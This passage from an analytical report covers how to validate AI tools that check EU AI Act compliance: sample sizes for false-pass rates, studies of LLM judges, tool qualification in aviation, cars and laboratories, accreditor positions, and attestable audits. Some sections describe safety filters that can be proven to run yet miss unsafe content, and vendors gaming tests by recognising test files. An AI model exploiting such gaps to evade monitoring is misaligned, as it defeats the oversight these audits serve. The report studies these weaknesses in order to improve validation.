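When the vendor changes the underlying model or the prompts, the organiser repeats the whole test. At the $3 per check that Yang and colleagues reported for PASTA, running 299 cases five times would cost only about $4,500. The organiser should compare the versions case by case, because a new version can have the same false-pass rate as the old one but miss different faults. Vendors that rent an LLM may not know when it has changed, since a model's name can be an alias that the developer points to a new version. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm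 for AI Evaluations* (2026) examines how evaluators can know which model they tested. A compliance vendor can deal with this by using a fixed version and recording its full identifier with every verdict.

### How many cases are enough

If a tool misses a share p of non-compliant cases, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 per cent, the organiser needs enough cases that a tool with a 1 per cent rate would get through without a miss at most one time in twenty:

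0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If a compliance tool catches all 299 known non-compliant cases in a test, the test shows with 95 per cent confidence that the tool's miss rate is below 1 per cent. With 40 cases and no misses, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2 per cent. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases.

| Misses in the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
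|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These figures apply to a single requirement. For the seven articles from 9 to 15, the vendor would need 2,093 cases in total to show a rate below 1 per cent for each article, or 413 to show a rate below 5 per cent.

AIReg-Bench has 24 excerpts per article, of which the researchers steered 16 towards a violation. Catching all 16 would show only that a model's false-pass rate for that article is probably below 17 per cent. Other benchmarks have had even less human checking. *EADC* (2026), a compliance benchmark for LLMs, checked its LLM judge against one legal expert's scores for 36 answers. The scores matched well on average, but even if all 36 answers had been clear violations and the judge had caught every one, its false-pass rate could still be as high as 8 per cent.

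A good tool can also fail a test of this size by bad luck. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 cases without a miss. A vendor that expects a few misses should plan a larger test from the start. If it adds cases only after a disappointing result, it is choosing its sample, much as a firm does when it reruns a bias test until the ratio looks right.

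The arithmetic also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the organiser takes ten good files and plants 30 different defects in each, which gives 300 cases. If a tool misreads one file, it may miss several of the defects in that file. With a correlation of 0.2 between cases from the same file, the 300 cases are equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and the organiser could claim only that the miss rate is below about 7 per cent.

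### Who judges the judges?

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) compares LLMs' compliance judgments with human annotations. The test set has 49 pairs of a user's question and a chatbot's answer, covering transparency, human oversight, data privacy, manipulation and prompt injection (hostile instructions in the input). For each pair, Dussert answered four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply about health encourages the user to consult a professional. In one pair, a user asks whether to take ibuprofen with an anticoagulant, a combination that can cause bleeding. The chatbot approves the combination and says "I checked the drug interactions". This answer fails all four transparency questions.

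Four small models that can run on a laptop then answered the same questions in three different orders. The table shows the share of their answers that matched Dussert's.

| Model | Original order | Reversed | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini (Microsoft) | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| gemma3:4b (Google) | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b (Alibaba) | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
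| mistral:7b (Mistral) | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Random guessing would get about half of such questions right, so none of these results would support a legal verdict. The effect of question order is more useful for validation. phi4-mini was stable when the questions were reversed, but its agreement on data privacy fell from 77.5 to 52.5 per cent when they were shuffled. Testing only the reversed order would have missed this weakness.

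mistral:7b was perfectly stable, with identical scores on every criterion in every order. Its written reasons also fitted its verdicts 93 per cent of the time. A model that gave nearly the same answer to every case would produce this pattern, and Dussert found that small models tend to answer "compliant" by default. A vendor that advertised only its tool's consistency could be selling something like this.

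Dussert also assigned each criterion to the model that had done best on it. This panel reached 72.6 per cent, against 69.1 for the best single model. But Dussert used the same 49 cases to choose the judges and to score the panel, so some of the gain is probably luck, and a hidden test set would show how much. Adding worked examples to the prompts barely changed qwen3's overall agreement, but raised its agreement by 43.7 points on prompt injection and lowered it by 30 on human oversight. An organiser that retested only the overall score would have missed both changes.

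The study is a small first attempt. Dussert alone wrote the questions and the right answers, and estimates that the figure for each criterion could be off by 15 points, or about 30 after accounting for the fact that the four questions in each case are related. The models are far weaker than those in commercial use in late 2026, and the cases are single chatbot answers, not technical documentation. Dussert concludes that such scores may be useful for internal monitoring but should not replace a formal legal audit. The design is still worth repeating on a larger scale.

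### Does the verdict depend on the law?

A tool can also reach the correct verdict without relying on the rule. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five LLMs compliance cases from 20 fields, each with the rule that governed it. They deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another field, or changed "must" to "must not", and left the case unchanged. Deleting the rule changed only 5.3 per cent of verdicts, replacing it 8.2 per cent, and reversing it 7.0 per cent. The four general-purpose models were right 90 to 92 per cent of the time with the rule and nearly as often without it.

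The models had probably matched the facts to what a violation usually looks like. This does no harm in ordinary cases, since an experienced lawyer also knows without opening the statute that selling medical records is illegal. It matters when the law changes or the case is unusual. A tool that judged the CV ranker by a general idea of good AI practice could pass a file that omits something only the Act requires.

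The result is easy to overstate. The prompts cut each rule off after 300 characters, so the decisive words may sometimes have been missing from the prompt. In cases where deleting the rule had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, replacing it changed 73 to 100 per cent of the verdicts, so the models could use a rule when they needed it. A high figure is expected here, because these cases were selected for being sensitive to the rule. On a set of contract cases, one model changed its verdict 32 per cent of the time, about four times as often as on the main set.

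The test costs very little because it needs no expert labels. Sadhu and colleagues suggest running it before deployment, and say a low score calls for scrutiny but doesn't prove the tool wrong. An organiser could add a few invented requirements, for example that the file must name a deputy for the person responsible for logs. No model can have learned these in training, so a tool that passes a file without the deputy's name is not applying the rule.

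### How aviation, carmakers and laboratories do it

In aviation, developers must formally validate, or "qualify", a software tool if it removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. This rule comes from DO-330, a 2011 standard used with the main standard for aircraft software. The effort required depends on what the tool could do wrong and how dangerous a fault in the aircraft software would be. A tool that writes code for the flight controls can introduce an error into the aircraft, so it faces the strictest of five levels. A tool that only checks code can at worst miss an error, so it faces a lower level, though the requirements can rise if the developer uses its results to skip other checks. Qualification applies to a particular use, so a developer reusing the tool elsewhere has to show that the evidence still holds.

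ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, classifies a tool by whether a malfunction could introduce or miss an error that affects safety, and by how likely somebody would be to notice. A tool whose errors someone would almost certainly catch needs no qualification. If nobody would notice them, the carmaker needs evidence such as a validation of the tool or an assessment of how its maker developed it.

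For the CV firm, both standards support the same conclusion as the FRC's guidance on auditors' tools, that a tool needs the most validation when its clean report is the last thing anyone reads before signing. The audit firms certified their own tools' calculations but left the data to the audit team, which falls well short of this.

Laboratories face a problem closer to that of an LLM judge, because their results vary. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for their competence, requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where this is possible, often through proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same sample to all the participants and scores each result by its distance from the agreed value:

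z = (laboratory's result − agreed value) / permitted spread

If the agreed level of lead in a water sample is 10.0 micrograms per litre and the permitted spread is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 11.2 has a z-score of 2.4. By convention, a score between 2 and 3 is a warning, and a laboratory that scores 3 or more has to find out what went wrong.

Compliance tools could take part in a similar scheme. An organiser would send the same files to twenty tools, and perhaps to some notified bodies, and publish how each did. Neither vendors nor buyers would have to trust anyone's own test. Laboratories have sometimes taken special care with samples they recognised as tests, and vendors could likewise have their lawyers work on any file that looked like a test. The organiser could prevent this by submitting the files through ordinary customer accounts.

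### What accreditors and notified bodies accept

National accreditation bodies check that certifiers, inspectors and laboratories are competent, so their view of AI matters more to a certifier than a vendor's does. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), a joint position by the British and German bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, explains how existing requirements apply to AI and adds no new ones. A certifier that introduces AI has to tell its accreditor what the AI does, what data or knowledge went into it and how far the certifier relies on it.

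The more a certifier relies on AI, the stronger its safeguards have to be. Translation software needs little scrutiny when used for emails about appointments, but much more when used for technical documentation that an assessor will judge. Where AI advises the assessor, the certifier has to validate it and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. AI may not make the final decision on conformity. The bulletin sets no acceptable error rate or minimum number of test cases, so a certifier could claim to have validated a tool on very little evidence until an accreditor objected.

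ISO's committee on conformity assessment, CASCO, has moved in the same direction. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) reviews three draft standards from the viewpoint of an accreditation body's employee. The draft on certifying people's skills requires certifiers to validate AI-supported results, keep human oversight and tell candidates when they are dealing with AI. The draft on inspection requires inspection methods and tools, including AI, to be validated and revalidated. Inspection bodies will have three years from publication to move to the new version, according to European Accreditation's *Highlights of the 59th General Assembly*.

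The draft on certification schemes may matter most to vendors. Under it, if a tool does the assessing on its own, the people who design, deploy or operate it count as indirectly performing conformity assessment. In a voluntary scheme that followed this standard, a seller would find it hard to argue that it only supplied software. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which brings together the older networks IAF and ILAC, now handles worldwide accreditation policy. It began work in January 2026, according to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

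Notified bodies already use AI, mostly for simple tasks. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports from a panel on medical devices that TÜV SÜD has an internal tool that checks whether files are complete, compares passages for consistency and finds references to standards. The company trained it on data from volunteer manufacturers, which suggests that an organiser of validation tests could find volunteers too. GMED, a French notified body, is considering similar uses. The lawyer Erik Vollebregt told the panel that the legal system rests on the "qualification of people and not qualification of AI models". He also said that some auditors' questions had become more polished and more numerous, which he took as a sign that they were using AI. European Accreditation's *Workshop organized by EA on AI and its use by NABs* reports that TÜV speakers at a 2025 workshop also described AI as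 an assistant for low-risk tasks.

The shortage of assessors that Team-NB warned about will create pressure to go further. Qualifying people rather than models worked well when people read the documentation themselves. If a highly qualified assessor reads only a summary, the qualification is little evidence that the check was good. TÜV SÜD's Sebastian Fischer made a similar point when he told the panel that decisions have to rest on the actual documentation.

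None of this helps the firm behind the CV ranker, because internal control involves no accredited body. The firm does not have to disclose which tool it used, and no one has to validate the tool.

### Proof that a test took place

An authority that receives a good test result from the CV firm has to trust that the firm ran the test it describes, on the version it sells, and reported the result correctly. Attestable audits replace some of this trust with cryptography. They use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into or alter. This environment can sign a statement of which program it ran.

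*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the auditor loads the test program and data into this environment in encrypted form, and the provider loads its model. The test runs inside, and the hardware signs a statement that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model, the program and the data. The statement then goes into a public log. An authority could use this to test the CV ranker on secret applications without seeing the firm's model, and an employer could later verify that its ranker is the version the authority tested. Keeping the test data secret also makes it harder for providers to tune their systems to it.

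The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors because its trusted environment did not support graphics chips. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80, nearly 50 times the $0.12 it cost with the same model on an unprotected graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues give a ratio of 21.7, but that leaves out the cost of the protection itself. They expect that suitable graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times. The bill for one audit is small either way. A bigger concern is that they had to compress the model to fit it, and it answered 51.4 per cent of a set of exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version on a graphics chip. A result for the compressed model is weak evidence about the full one if the difference in performance could decide whether it passes.

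The method also works for the compliance tool itself. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies it to an AI that assesses grant applications. A compliance vendor could likewise prove that the version it validated was the one that issued a verdict. The proof is only as reliable as the hardware, the hardware maker's signing system and the list of approved versions. Vendors that rent their LLM cannot yet extend the proof to it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to verify what AI systems do, found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented a service that would allow this, and that Google did not offer one for its hosted Gemini models.

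Proof that a check ran does not show that the check was accurate. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves an AI agent's answers went through a safety filter. The system detected all 210 of their attempts to tamper with the filter's code, the signed statement or the answer, but the filter recognised only 54 per cent of unsafe content. A user could therefore receive a valid proof with an unsafe answer, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise it as proof of safety.

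The earlier cases show the limits of attestable audits. If the New York auditors who used random scores had run one, it would have proved that they used exactly those scores. An attestable audit would not stop a firm from testing twenty versions of the ranker in private and having the best one attested. It also would not expose a system like Volkswagen's, because the cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, observes that a trusted environment faithfully runs whatever code it receives.

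### The cost, and the law that nobody has settled

Most of the cost of validation is experts' time. The experts in Marino and colleagues' study took about twenty minutes per excerpt. At that rate, three experts reading 299 excerpts would need 299 hours in total for one article and 2,093 hours for seven, which would cost about €314,000 at an assumed €150 an hour. Having three experts assess 299 whole files at €7,500 per assessment would cost €6.7 million, more than the annual revenue of a vendor with 1,000 customers paying €6,000 a year. Putting several defects in each file would reduce the number of files needed but make the cases less independent.

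A vendor will not pay this alone, and if one did and published the cases, it would give its competitors a test set. It makes more sense for many vendors, or the Commission, to pay for a shared bank of cases kept by an independent organiser. In the meantime, a small vendor could aim for 59 cases per article and truthfully claim a rate below 5 per cent. That claim would be modest by the standards of compliance marketing, but few vendors publish any figure.

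The more fundamental objection is that nobody can count false passes until somebody decides what counts as compliant. No court has said how representative the CV ranker's training data must be, and AIReg-Bench's experts sometimes gave the same excerpt opposite scores. Even a few wrong labels would distort the results. If 3 per cent of the "non-compliant" files were in fact compliant, a perfect tool would pass about nine of 299 and appear to have a false-pass rate of 3 per cent, so even its vendor could not show a rate below 1 per cent.

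This is a limit for words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative". It does not affect the planted cases in which the firm invented a bias test or contradicted itself about the source of its training data, since no reading of the Act makes those acceptable. The organiser can also separate the files on which all the experts agree from the rest. If they agree on 310 of 400, the false-pass rate is calculated from the non-compliant files among those 310. On the other 90, a good tool should flag the point as unresolved and refer it to a person. The organiser has to publish figures for both groups, because a vendor could otherwise report only the easy cases.

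Vendors who object that the law is too unsettled for anyone to call a tool's "compliant" verdict wrong also undermine their own product, because the same uncertainty would leave the tool without a basis for that verdict.

The uncertainty should shrink as authorities and courts decide cases. In *Beyond Case Law*, two raters with no special legal training reached a kappa of 0.88 because every question came with an official answer to compare against. Once authorities and courts have ruled on Articles 9 to 15, an organiser can correct the labels on its old cases and rerun every tool on them. Some tools will score lower after the first important ruling because they had learned what commentators expected the law to mean.
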